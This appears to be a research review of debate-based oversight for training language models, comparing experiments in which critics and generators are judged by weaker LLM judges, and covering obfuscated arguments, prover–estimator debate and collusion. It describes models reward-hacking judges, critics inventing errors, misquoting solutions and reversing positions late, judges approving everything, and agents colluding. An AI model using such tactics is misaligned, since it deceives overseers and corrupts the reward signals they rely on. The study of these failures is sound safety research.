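RLVR produced the best answers but also the largest gap between reward on training problems and reward on held-out ones. The gap was smaller with an LLM judge. Kenton and colleagues repeated the RLVR and baseline runs with a fifth of the training problems. RLVR learned the training problems faster and did worse on new ones, as expected from overfitting. In the baseline run, the gap grew only slightly, and reward hacking began sooner.

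A judge's weaknesses appear to be much the same on every question, whereas mathematical skills are specific to certain problems. A phrase that wins approval for a bad geometry solution may work just as well on a counting problem. A small gap between training and held-out reward is therefore not evidence of healthy learning when the reward comes from a judge. Removing most of the questions on which a trick works may also not be enough to prevent the trick, since the policy can learn it from those that remain.

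### Weakening the judge

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its response to under 50 words, so it could rarely solve a problem itself. Without a critic, the policy hacked this judge very quickly. Adding a critic slowed the decline in MCC, and adding a rebuttal from the generator slowed it further. The three setups ranked in the same order on accuracy.

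With a rebuttal, the weakened judge produced nearly the same accuracy as the normal judge did with a critique alone. Its MCC started lower but declined at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues infer that how quickly a judge deteriorates may matter more than how good it is at the start. This makes sense if the judge's initial errors are mostly random, because random errors slow learning without consistently favouring bad answers. A falling MCC, however, means that the policy is learning to trigger the judge's errors repeatedly.

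### Telling the players to mislead the judge

In another experiment, the generator's prompt told it to write a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. Its accuracy started much lower than with the ordinary prompt. At first its solutions contained unexplained leaps, and sometimes revealed the instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Over roughly the first fifth of training it learned to ignore the instruction, and its accuracy then reached about the same peak as with the ordinary prompt. This happened with and without a critic, but with a critic the peak was higher and the judge was more robust.

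The likely reason is that solving a problem correctly was an easier way to win than hiding an error. The same explanation fits the results when the weakened judge worked alone. The generator first learned to give correct answers, which raised its reward, and then learned to fool the judge. By then there was less reward left to gain, and hacking progressed more slowly than with the ordinary prompt.

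With the weakened judge, Kenton and colleagues also told the critic to argue for the wrong verdict, whatever the generator had written. The generator reached roughly the same peak accuracy as in ordinary debate, but the judge's MCC was worse. The critic kept inventing errors, since lying about a correct solution earns it reward in ordinary debate too. Training thus corrected the player whose instructions conflicted with the reward, but not the critic, whose instructions often agreed with it.

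Overriding a sentence in a prompt is a mild test. A policy that learned to deceive during earlier training might be much harder to change, but Kenton and colleagues leave that case to later work.

### Checking that the game has settled

A steady win rate in self-play doesn't prove that learning has stopped. If the generator wins 60% of debates at one point in training and 60% later, both players may have stayed the same or improved equally. They could also be cycling through strategies, with each player dropping a strategy when its opponent learns to counter it and returning to it once the opponent can no longer do so.

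Cross-play can separate these cases by matching players from different stages of training. For example, a generator might win 60% of debates against the critic from its own stage, both early and late in training. If the later generator wins 70% against the earlier critic, and the earlier generator wins 50% against the later critic, both players must have improved.

Kenton and colleagues matched each checkpoint with opponents from 5% earlier and 5% later in training. The critic kept improving until about 25% of training and the generator until about 40%, when accuracy also levelled off. Neither showed consistent progress after those points. They saw no clear cycles, though matching checkpoints so close together in training would not reveal a strategy that disappeared and came back much later.

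Training stalled in a different way in Guan and Hou's prover–estimator experiment. The prover's policy hardly changed, its average reward stayed mostly negative, and the estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60%. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters also failed to learn. Numbers can therefore be stable either because two players have reached a balance or because neither has learned anything, and only a separate measure such as answer accuracy can distinguish the two.

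### Alternatives that did worse

Two simpler remedies that don't need a critic made reward hacking worse. In the first, the judge compared two solutions to the same problem and gave the one it preferred a reward of 1 and the other 0. Kenton and colleagues hoped that a wrong solution would look less convincing beside a correct one. But the judge often chose for reasons other than correctness, and the policy hacked this reward faster than it hacked the baseline reward, even though the total number of judgments was the same.

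The second remedy required the generator to write short numbered steps so the judge could check them one by one. Accuracy peaked below the baseline and then fell faster. Kenton and colleagues speculate that satisfying the format left the generator less capacity for the mathematics.

Both remedies make the judge's task easier but add no information about the solution, whereas a critic that finds an error may tell the judge something new. Debate still did not match the results obtained with the answer key, and another experiment suggests where part of the shortfall arises.

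Kenton and colleagues trained a critic on its own, using a fixed set of solutions and the answer key. It learned reasonably well when rewarded for classifying solutions correctly, but only slowly when rewarded for persuading the frozen judge of the correct verdict. The critic could apparently recognise many errors that it couldn't get the judge to accept. The judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or the judge may have changed them too rarely. The critic's task was also more demanding than in debate, because it had to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones.

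### A run in which the judge got worse

Kenton and colleagues compare their work with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), which also trained a generator and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The generator and critic were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, and the main judge was Llama 3.1 8B. The questions were the harder ones from the MATH dataset. Each training step used 512 debates, and a run of 100 steps cost about $250.

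Wells and colleagues tested two forms of debate. In the shorter one, the critic replied once to the generator's answer. In the longer one, the generator then wrote a rebuttal and the critic gave a final reply. They also trained the generator with the judge alone and with the answer key.

With the Llama judge, both forms of debate produced more accurate answers than the judge alone, but less accurate answers than the answer key. In the longer form, the judge's accuracy dropped sharply after the first 50 steps, mainly because the critic had learned to persuade it to reject correct answers. The generator's answers still kept getting more accurate.

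This is possible because the training algorithm compares each answer with others to the same question. Suppose the judge at first accepts 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, and the critic later lowers these rates to 20% and 5%. The judge now rejects most correct answers, but a correct answer still receives 0.15 more reward on average than a wrong one. The generator can keep learning from that difference, although it has shrunk from 0.40. If the critic led the judge to reject everything, all answers would receive the same reward and the generator would stop learning.

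Wells and colleagues repeated the experiment with the Qwen model as judge. This judge was nearly perfect at the start, so the critic had little to add, and all the methods gave similar results. Like the earlier judge, it rejected more correct answers as training went on, but the change was slower and smaller.

These results come from a single random seed per method, although Wells and colleagues describe them as consistent with their other experiments. They also put more work into the debate prompts than the baseline prompts, which may have favoured debate.

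### What could explain the difference

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Questions | Contest problems with room to improve | Hard MATH problems, largely within the policy's ability |
| Length limit for critiques | 50 to 150 words | 768 tokens |
| Last word | Critic, or generator if there is a rebuttal | Critic |
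| Debate runs | Four, pooled | One seed per form |
| Generator's accuracy | Above the baseline, then steady | Above the baseline and rising |
| Judge | Steady for most of training | Increasingly rejects correct answers |

Kenton and colleagues emphasise that the Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems. They think this is why Wells and colleagues had to handicap it by limiting each piece of writing to 768 tokens. When most answers are right, a critic that earns reward only by lowering the judge's score has few real errors to report. If 90% of answers are correct, it can win honestly at most 10% of the time, and every further win requires misleading the judge.

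The length limit may matter at least as much. At a typical rate of three words for every four tokens, 768 tokens allow a critique of nearly 600 words, about four times the longest that Kenton and colleagues permitted. In their preliminary runs without a limit, the critic won almost every debate and accuracy collapsed. They now think a critic will fool the judge unless something restrains it, which is close to what Wells and colleagues observed.

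The strength of the judge probably mattered too, since the weaker judge within each study deteriorated more. The order of turns may also have contributed, as the sharpest decline came when the critic could answer the rebuttal and the generator could not reply.

Each group tested a stronger and a weaker judge, but neither repeated its experiment with the other's questions or models, so the evidence isn't enough to rank these factors. Despite their different headlines, both studies found that a critic improved the generator's answers and that an unrestrained critic learned to fool the judge. They disagree mainly about how much harm this does. Accuracy collapsed in DeepMind's unrestricted runs but not in the Qwen ones, though it might have in a longer Qwen run.

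### An earlier result from reading comprehension

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) provided the first clear sign that training debaters could help a judge. It used a different kind of task, in which each question about a short story had one right and one wrong answer. Two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model could read the story, and each argued for its assigned answer. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts, saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted.

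The researchers trained the debaters on transcripts of earlier debates. They then had each debater write pairs of alternative speeches, estimated how confident each speech would leave the judge, and used a variant of DPO to favour the more persuasive speech in each pair. They kept the judge fixed, unlike in Anthropic's experiment the previous year.

The debaters' win rate against other checkpoints rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge's accuracy on 433 questions rose by 4 percentage points. When the researchers trained a consultant to persuade the same judge without an opponent, it became more persuasive, but the judge's accuracy did not improve.

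After training, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story, while the consultant quoted 70% fewer and repeated itself more. Debaters' success with the training judge had a correlation of 0.98 with their success with GPT-4o, which was not used in training. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had learned to exploit the training judge's quirks.

This was encouraging, but it measured the judge's accuracy with debaters that had to defend a wrong answer half the time, so it could not show whether a policy would give better answers. Part of the benefit may have come from the debaters quoting evidence that the judge lacked, as in other reading-comprehension tests.

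### Does the critic need training?

Leaving the critic untrained would halve the number of updates and remove its incentive to learn tricks. The studies disagree about whether this would work. Frozen critics did not help in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, while Arcadia Alignment saw no overall gain from selecting stronger critiques.

*RLAC* reports that a critic trained alongside the generator works better than a fixed one for both biographies and code. On code, the method had the highest average score of those compared, 56.6 with an instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, while using 9% of the training data. But an outside tool checks this critic's claims. When an LLM judges them instead, training can make the critic better at persuading the judge rather than at finding errors.

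Differences in how long the optimisation ran may explain much of the disagreement. A frozen judge and a frozen critic together form one fixed grader, which is more accurate than the judge alone but has its own weaknesses. In a post about their results, Kenton and colleagues hypothesise that strong optimisation will eventually exploit any fixed source of reward, however intelligent. Arcadia Alignment suggests that its selection may have been too weak to expose those weaknesses. It also had too few samples to detect a small benefit from a better critic.

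For a long training run, the evidence therefore weakly favours training the critic over keeping it frozen. Kenton and colleagues give no detailed results for their runs with frozen critics, and those critics, which they accessed through an API, may have differed from the policy in other ways. Freezing the critic partway through training might also work, since it showed little improvement after the first quarter in their cross-play results.

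### When does a rebuttal help?

Rebuttals helped in some experiments but not in others. Elasky and colleagues saw no benefit without training, Arcadia Alignment's results depended on the task, and rebuttals helped in DeepMind's training runs only when the judge was weakened. In the 2024 reading experiments, the judge was as accurate after one round of speeches as after two, and arguments written without seeing the opponent's worked almost as well as real debate (75% versus 77%).

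Rebuttals may be useful when the critic makes false claims that the judge can't check, which would explain most of these results. The critics in Elasky and colleagues' tests weren't trained to win and rarely objected to correct answers, so there was little to rebut. DeepMind's trained critic, facing the weakened judge, often misquoted the solution or accused the generator of misreading the problem. A judge that reasons at length can look back and see that a quotation is false, but one limited to 50 words benefits from having the generator point it out.

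The transcripts give this explanation some support. When the generator had a rebuttal, the weakened judge discussed the mathematics more often in its short evaluations and was less easily swayed by the critic. But the generator also used the extra turn to write in capital letters and make accusations against its opponent, so the exchange became no more honest.

Who speaks last also seems to matter. In Wells and colleagues' longer debate, the critic could reply to the generator's rebuttal, and the judge deteriorated badly. In DeepMind's version, the rebuttal ended the debate. The experiments differed in too many other ways to prove that this was the reason, but a developer who adds a rebuttal to protect correct answers would be safer letting the generator speak last.

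### How far mathematics can take the argument

These measurements were possible because every competition mathematics problem has a known answer. Debate may also have looked better on these problems than it would on the tasks developers need it for, because a critic can expose a wrong calculation by redoing it. There may be no single fact that settles whether a research plan is promising or a summary is fair, and on such questions a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one.

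When only the final answer is scored, a solution with two errors that cancel out counts as correct, both in the reported accuracy and under RLVR, so the policy can learn bad reasoning from it. Scoring this way also makes the judge's job harder, because a real error in the solution doesn't prove that the answer is wrong. Rewarding sound reasoning would make the errors the critic finds more useful, but measuring the accuracy of that reward would require more than a list of final answers.

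The capability gap between judge and policy was also modest, and both came from the same family of models. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a person overseeing a far more capable system might fail in different ways, but argue that their setup may still be realistic because developers are likely to use one generation of models to judge the next.

They mainly hope that debate will stop training from rewarding misconduct, such as a coding agent altering the tests it is supposed to pass. They fear that a model rewarded for this could come to treat cheating as acceptable in general. The experiments show that a critic can prevent some mistaken rewards in mathematics, but did not measure whether the resulting model was more honest outside mathematics.

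## When the critic wins without being right

A critic gives the judge objections to consider, but it is also rewarded for lowering the judge's score for the answer. Its reward is 1 minus that score, so a false objection earns the critic as much reward as a true one if it lowers the score equally. In the simplest form of debate, the critic also speaks last, so the generator can't correct a false objection before the judge decides.

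A critic rewarded for lowering the judge's score can gain more by attacking correct answers than wrong ones. Suppose the judge would give a correct answer 0.8 and a wrong one 0.4 without a critique. A critic persuasive enough to bring any score down to 0.1 gains 0.7 by attacking the correct answer and only 0.3 by attacking the wrong one. Real errors are usually easier to argue about, which makes wrong answers more attractive to attack, but they become rarer as the generator improves.

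### What critics learned to do

Critiques grew much longer when Kenton and colleagues set no word limit. They attribute the critic's easy wins in those runs to verbosity bias, the tendency of LLM judges to find longer arguments more convincing regardless of their content.

With a limit in place, the critic often conceded early in training but rarely did so later. It learned to point out skipped steps and unjustified claims, which the judge found convincing. It also learned to quibble about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. Quibbles rarely won a majority of the judge's eight verdicts, but they sometimes won a few. Each verdict won added 0.125 to the critic's reward, so the critic scored higher by quibbling than by conceding.

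In one example from late in training, a capable judge withstood a critic's bluff. The problem was to find every x that makes log₂ x, 1 + log₄ x and log₈ 4x consecutive terms of a geometric sequence. The generator correctly answered 64 and 1/4, and checked separately that no solution has a first term of zero. The critic claimed there was a "single, outcome-changing error" in the handling of that special case, a phrase taken from its own instructions, and objected that there might be other solutions. The judge reworked the algebra, found no error and accepted the answer.

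Such bluffs easily fooled the weakened judge, which could not reason at length. Besides inventing quotations, the critic used bold type and capital letters for emphasis. Almost all its valid objections were about copying mistakes in the solution. In their post, Kenton and colleagues describe critics demanding a ruling against the generator because of a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw", and acknowledge that this looks like judge exploitation.

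Wells and colleagues saw a more damaging version. Their critics learned to condemn every answer in harsh, emotive language, repeatedly calling it incomplete or insufficient as a proof. In the longer debates, some critics first wrote that the answer appeared correct and then denounced it in their final turn. This made the generator's only rebuttal useless, because it came before any objection. Wells and colleagues mainly blame the game's rules, which reward the critic only for rejection and give it the last word.

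### Competitive pressure and tone

Language models can adopt this style without being trained to. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 discuss the same tasks under two sets of instructions. One described an ordinary group discussion, and the other told each model that only one participant could win and that losers would be removed from the platform. In a further version, an impartial judge commented on the proposals after every round.

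Another model rated the messages for flattery, inflammatory language, exaggerated self-praise and attacks on other participants. Higher ratings in the table mean more of this behaviour.

| Task | Measure | Ordinary discussion | Threat of removal | Threat of removal, with impartial judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard factual questions | Accuracy | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Hard factual questions | Competitive behaviour | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
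| Open research questions | Factual accuracy of claims | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Open research questions | Competitive behaviour | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Persuasive essays | Factual accuracy of claims | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Persuasive essays | Competitive behaviour | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

Self-praise increased most, followed by inflammatory language and personal attacks. Flattery stayed rare, except when the judge favoured particular participants regardless of what they wrote. The impartial judge calmed the discussion, but accuracy on the factual questions halved. Ma and colleagues suggest that its comments made the models converge too early and discouraged the guesses that hard searches need.

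These figures show that the models can already write in this style, which matters because reinforcement learning most easily amplifies what a policy already writes. They do not predict how a trained critic will behave, because developers do not have to threaten a critic with removal. The ratings were also about six times higher on the open-ended tasks than on the factual questions, so competition mathematics may understate how much a critic would bluster on the tasks where developers most need an LLM judge.

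### Does a dishonest critic matter?

Kenton and colleagues tolerate a lying critic because the developer keeps only the generator's first answer. Wells and colleagues also consider this defensible if only the quality of the answers matters. Lying would undermine training if it led the judge to reject every answer, because the generator would get no information, but a critic may cause far fewer rejections than that.

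In the previous section's example, a critic lowers the judge's acceptance rate from 80% to 20% for correct answers and from 40% to 5% for wrong ones. Suppose the generator writes one correct and one wrong answer to a question, and the judge gives eight independent verdicts on each. The table shows how often each answer would get the higher score.

| Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answer scores higher | Tie | Wrong answer scores higher |
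|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 93% | 5% | 2% |
| 20% | 5% | 70% | 22% | 8% |
| 5% | 5% | 24% | 52% | 24% |

*Calculated from invented acceptance rates.*

In the second row, the judge rejects four out of five correct answers, but a correct answer still comes out ahead almost nine times as often as a wrong one. The generator can keep improving, as it did in Wells and colleagues' runs, though more slowly than with the judge in the first row. In the third row, the critic has removed that advantage, and the ranking is random.

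This depends on averaging several verdicts. If the reward were a single majority vote, nearly every answer in the second row would score 0, and most comparisons would be ties.

Some training algorithms make the last stage worse. GRPO divides rewards by their spread within the group, so if one wrong answer gets a single stray favorable verdict and the others get none, it counts as much as if every verdict had favored it. Wells and colleagues subtracted the group's average without dividing by the spread, so small differences in reward produced small updates.

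The ranking could also reverse. A long, careful solution gives the critic more lines to misquote than a short wrong one, so bluffs might do more harm to good answers. Training would then favour answers that are hard to attack over correct ones. Neither group reported this, but the critic's reward does nothing to prevent it.

### Remedies and their costs

Word limits are the only restriction on the critic with clear support from training runs. At 150 words, the loosest limit Kenton and colleagues used, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate, though the generator's accuracy held steady.

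A word limit also restricts honest critics. The critique in the previous section that exposed the mistake about the cubic equation was about 70 words long, so a critic with a 50-word limit would have had to leave something out. Contest solutions are short, and an error that depends on several files of a large program could take far more words to explain. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that limits may suppress substantive objections and let subtle flaws through.

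The critic can also exceed the limit and accept the penalty. At 0.002 per word, the invented rate used earlier, 100 extra words add a penalty of 0.2. The critic still gains if those words lower the judge's score by more than 0.2, so a developer may have to raise the rate as the critic becomes more persuasive.

Wells and colleagues propose a large penalty for the critic whenever the generator can show that an objection is spurious. In practice, the same judge the critic is fooling would decide whether the generator has succeeded. Suppose a true objection earns the critic 0.5 more than silence would, and a successful refutation subtracts 1. If the judge wrongly accepts 40% of the generator's refutations of true objections, objecting still gains the critic 0.1 on average. If it accepts 60%, objecting loses 0.1, and an honest critic gets more reward by staying silent. The penalty therefore works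 best with a judge that can already tell good objections from bad ones.

They also propose having both players write their closing statements at the same time, so that neither can tailor its statement to the other's. But a critic could still agree at first and reverse itself at the end, since the generator would not see the reversal before writing its own statement. Requiring the critic to commit to a position, as Elasky and colleagues do, would address that trick directly. Giving the generator the last word would at least let it reply. Wells and colleagues worry that fixing one trick at a time may only reveal subtler ones.

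Both groups found that a stronger judge resists bluffs better. But it costs more per verdict, and debate is meant for policies stronger than any available judge. Warnings in the judge's prompt, like those Kenton and colleagues used, are cheaper but less reliable.

### Paying the critic for the truth

The most direct remedy is to reward the critic when the judge reaches the right verdict, whatever that verdict is. When Kenton and colleagues tested this (see the previous section), the critic was slow to learn how to convince the judge.

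Part of the reason may be that the critic had little to gain. If a judge working alone is right about 84% of answers, even a perfect critic can raise its own average reward only from 0.84 to 1. A critic rewarded for rejections can gain much more, because it can earn reward on every answer the judge would otherwise accept.

This remedy also requires known answers, and a developer who has them can use them to reward the generator directly. The remedy would be more useful if a critic trained on mathematics stayed truthful on questions without an answer key, but Kenton and colleagues did not test whether it does.

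### Errors that nobody can find

A careful judge could have checked most of the false objections described so far. An objection is harder to check when the critic claims that something is wrong but can't say what.

One debate with the weakened judge came close to this. The task was to find r + s, given that y = ¾x, xʸ = yˣ, and x + y = r/s in lowest terms. The generator correctly found x + y = 448/81 and answered 529. The critic identified no error but urged the judge to look closely at a derivative in the solution. The generator replied that the derivative was standard, and the judge accepted the answer.

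If a judge gives weight to such vague doubts, the critic can win without evidence, but if the judge ignores them, the generator can win by hiding an error well enough. Barnes and Christiano named this dilemma the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020), after running debates between people about physics questions. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither can find the faulty step.

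They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The honest debater says that the number has prime factors, citing a quick test that detects composite numbers without finding their factors, and offers a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks some number X and makes two claims:

1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor less than X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor greater than X.

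At least one claim must be false, but if the honest debater could always tell which, they could factor the number. The dishonest debater can likewise insist that a step in the honest proof must be wrong, without knowing which. The judge sees two long arguments, and each debater claims that the other's contains an error somewhere.

Checking a few steps of a long argument doesn't help much. If one step in a thousand-step argument is false, checking 20 at random finds it 2% of the time. Small doubts also add up quickly. If 30 steps are each 99% likely to be right and their errors are independent, the argument has a 74% chance of being sound. At 96% per step, the chance falls to 29%. In the partial honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped out, the debaters' largest disagreement about any final step was between roughly 100% and 96%.

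"Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem" argues that its RSA example probably wouldn't fool a judge in practice, because the honest debater might explain that checking the proof is much easier than factoring the number. Honest and dishonest arguments about physics were harder to tell apart. To build a dishonest one, a debater repeatedly picks a relevant claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then argues that each claim is true and supports the answer. After enough repetitions, a wrong answer rests on several false claims, and even the person who built the argument may not know which ones are false.

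Barnes and Christiano conclude that debate can be trusted only when an argument is small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to overturn it. They had changed the rules to deal with evasive debaters, ambiguous wording and misleading implications, but found no fix for obfuscation. Obfuscation was not measured in any of the language-model training runs described here, so it remains a predicted failure for trained critics and generators.

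### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, address the dilemma by letting the opponent express doubt without locating the error. The full protocol, first published in 2025, works as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question. The estimator gives the probability that the main claim is true.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims that would settle it.
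3. The estimator gives probabilities for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A program draws one combination at random using those probabilities, and works out whether it makes the main claim true. The prover gains if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. The prover chooses one subclaim, and steps 2 to 5 repeat with that subclaim as the new main claim.
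6. When a claim is simple enough, a human judge decides it directly, and that verdict replaces the random draw.

The prover's reward in each round is

ρ^(−k) × s × (outcome − p),

where p is the estimator's earlier probability for the current claim and the outcome is 1 for true and 0 for false. The prover's prediction s is 1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The number of rounds left is k, and ρ is a constant of at least 1 that makes later rounds worth more. The estimator receives the opposite amount. At the start, the prover can also earn a small bonus that depends on how well its answer agrees with the estimator's first probability.

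Suppose the main claim is that at least two of three studies hold up, and all three do. A dishonest estimator gives the claim a probability of 0.3, and the prover says this is too low. The estimator then loses whether or not its probabilities for the individual studies are consistent with 0.3. If it gives each study an independent probability of 0.9, the probability that at least two hold up is 0.97, and the prover gains 0.67 on average before scaling. To stay consistent with 0.3, the estimator would have to give at least one study a probability of 0.53 or less. The prover picks that study, the judge confirms that it holds up, and the prover gains at least 0.47.

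Suppose the prover is dishonest and splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, though neither player knows which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and the main claim a probability near zero. The subclaim the prover picks will be true about 90% of the time, so the prover can't gain by predicting that the estimate is too high or too low, and the estimator avoids defeat without finding the error.

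### What the guarantee assumes

An honest prover is guaranteed to win only if two conditions hold. It must be able to answer every subclaim correctly, and its argument must be stable. Stability means that if every subclaim's probability is within ε of the truth, the main claim's probability is within ρε of the truth. In the example of the three studies, ρ is 1.5. If a claim instead needs all ten of its steps to be true, ρ is 10, because the estimator can give each step a 10% chance of being false and arrange these chances so that exactly one step is always false. The main claim's probability then falls to zero.

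This makes long chains of reasoning hard to defend. The honest prover's guaranteed average reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the debate breaks a claim down. With d = 3, that is about 0.20 for ρ = 1.5 but only 0.0001 for ρ = 10. An estimator can therefore win without being right by spreading small doubts across a correct but fragile argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because the protocol cannot distinguish true arguments from false ones when both are unstable. For mathematical claims, they suggest requiring proofs that a computer can check.

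Catching a dishonest prover doesn't require a stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any fixed prover, some estimator can keep the prover's average reward close to what its share of correct answers has earned, with bounded extra computation. The bound grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step. Going from three subclaims to ten multiplies this factor by about two million.

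The proof builds the estimator with an algorithm that needs the true answers, so nobody could run it on the hard questions debate is meant for. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but not that training will find one. It also assumes that the estimator can use the prover's abilities, so the guarantee may not hold if the prover is a much stronger model. The guarantee is also only about average rewards across many questions, so an individual verdict can still be wrong.

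The theory's main theorem contained an error in an earlier preprint because of how the preprint defined stability. Three researchers, who later became co-authors, found and corrected the error. The definition given here is the corrected one.

### An attempt to train it

Guan and Hou tried to train a prover and an estimator on questions about long passages from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark. The main claim was that a particular multiple-choice answer was correct. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash stood in for the human judge, and each final claim was checked several times and decided by majority vote. Neither player clearly improved.

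A sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version suggests why. The prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, so settling one did almost nothing to resolve the main question. The estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 at every level, even though its prompt included the passage. A careful reader could have answered these questions, so hedging was less sensible here than it is when neither player can know the answer.

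The prover also had little opportunity to learn. Guan and Hou updated the 1-billion-parameter prover every fifth iteration and trained it for no more than 100 iterations. That allowed at most 20 updates, so it is not surprising that its policy barely changed. They trained the larger models for longer, but the 8-billion-parameter version took four days to complete just 120 iterations.

Guan and Hou departed from the theory in several ways. They trained the estimator on correctness labels for the subclaims, whereas the protocol gives it only the opposite of the prover's reward. Training on labels should have made the estimator's job easier, so noisy labels or a weak model are more likely than the protocol's incentives to explain why it did not improve. They also kept the debates shallow to save computation, but obfuscation depends on arguments too large to search. They built no arguments with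 hidden flaws and did not measure obfuscation.

Guan and Hou list small models, shallow debates and limited computing power among the likely causes of the failure, but the experiment cannot separate these from a flaw in the incentives. It does show that a small model will not learn the protocol just because honesty should win in theory. It provides very little evidence about whether a capable model could learn the protocol, or whether the protocol would stop that model from hiding errors.

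Their proposed next steps would make a better test. They would start with claims that a program can check, and measure whether each subclaim bears on the claim above it. They would then train the estimator until its probabilities are reliable before letting the prover learn against it. Deep debates with deliberately hidden flaws would come last, once both players can handle ordinary ones.

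## Collusion between agents, and judges that drift with the policy

A critic that bluffs still opposes the generator. Debate training would fail in a different way if the agents stopped opposing each other, or if the judge gradually came to approve whatever the policy writes. In both cases, the reward would rise while the answers stayed the same or got worse.

Collusion occurs when two or more agents abandon their assigned roles to their joint benefit, so the reward stops tracking quality. It differs from judge exploitation, in which one player fools a judge that is still doing its job. Agents may drift into collusion without any plan, because they earn more reward when they go easy on each other. They may also coordinate deliberately because they share a goal that their developer did not give them.

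A developer can often spot an incentive for leniency by writing out the rewards. Deliberate coordination is harder to rule out because it depends on the goals the models already have.

### Rewards for agreement

Suppose a developer trains two judges and gives each a reward of 1 when their verdicts match. If both always approve, each earns 1 every time. If they judge honestly and independently, and each is right 80% of the time, their verdicts match when both are right or both are wrong:

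0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

Honest judging therefore earns less than approving everything. Whether training would lead honest judges there depends on how good the answers are.

| Judges' behaviour | Reward when 50% of answers are correct | Reward when 90% of answers are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Both judge honestly | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| One always approves, the other judges honestly | 0.50 | 0.74 |
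| Both always approve | 1 | 1 |

*Calculated for two independent judges that are each 80% accurate.*

When half the answers are correct, a judge that starts approving everything agrees with its honest partner less often and so earns less reward. When 90% are correct, the same change raises its reward from 0.68 to 0.74. Approving everything earns more once over 80% of answers are correct, so a generator that improves past that point could lead the judges to approve everything.

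*Sci-CoE* (2026) describes a similar problem when a solver and a verifier train together. If the verifier earns its reward when solutions pass its checks, it can use trivial checks, such as whether the answer is in the right format. Nearly every solution then passes, and the solver learns nothing about correctness.

Peer prediction, a method from economics, rewards agents for being informative instead of for agreeing. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one agent's answer before and after reading another agent's answer. The agent whose answer the expert read earns

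log(probability after) − log(probability before).

Two judges that always approve get zero reward, because the expert can already predict their verdicts. Suppose that both judge honestly with 80% accuracy and that half the answers are correct. The expert initially gives a judge a 0.5 probability of approving, and raises it to 0.68 after seeing the other judge approve. The reward is ln(0.68/0.5), or 0.31, when the verdicts match and ln(0.32/0.5), or −0.45, when they differ. The average is about 0.07, so honest judging now earns more than approving everything.

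Qiu and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives a higher reward, provided the agents and the expert share the same prior beliefs. If their beliefs differ, the result still holds approximately when the pool of agents and experts is large and varied. The proof guarantees honesty but not accuracy, because judges who share a misconception can predict each other well and earn reward for reporting it.

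In a training test, peer prediction restored most of the truthfulness that an 8-billion-parameter model had lost when it was trained to deceive, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. But the training used DPO on a fixed set of 120,000 answer pairs, so the model could not adapt to the score over many rounds the way it would in reinforcement learning.

### Why debaters have nothing to share

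In a constant-sum debate, one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose a critic finds an error that would lower a solution's score from 0.9 to 0.4. If the critic stays silent, the generator gains 0.5 and the critic loses 0.5. Taking turns staying silent wouldn't help either, because the players' combined reward is 1 in every debate.

This protection can weaken in several ways. When one model plays both roles, it earns a total of 1 from every debate, whatever the judge decides, so a training algorithm that credited it with this total would reward sham and real debates equally. Kenton and colleagues avoid this by scoring each turn only with the reward of the player who wrote it.

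Side penalties give both players a shared interest in avoiding them. Suppose that in a debate with a rebuttal, both players exceed the word limit by 100 words, and the penalty is 0.002 per extra word, the invented rate used earlier. If their extra words cancel out and the judge's score stays at 0.5, each player receives a reward of 0.3, when both could have received 0.5 by being brief. This shared interest is harmless as long as the developer wants brevity. A penalty on the number of objections would be riskier, because the players could avoid it by hardly arguing at all. Even then, either player could gain by raising an extra objection whenever it added more to that player's score than the penalty took away.

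Mixed rewards can give opponents a reason to cooperate. Under the rule Elasky and colleagues propose, if the critic agrees with an answer and the judge finds it wrong, the critic and the generator each lose 1. Once the critic has agreed, both players do better if the judge approves the answer, whether or not it is correct. If the debate continues after that point, the judge hears both players argue for the answer.

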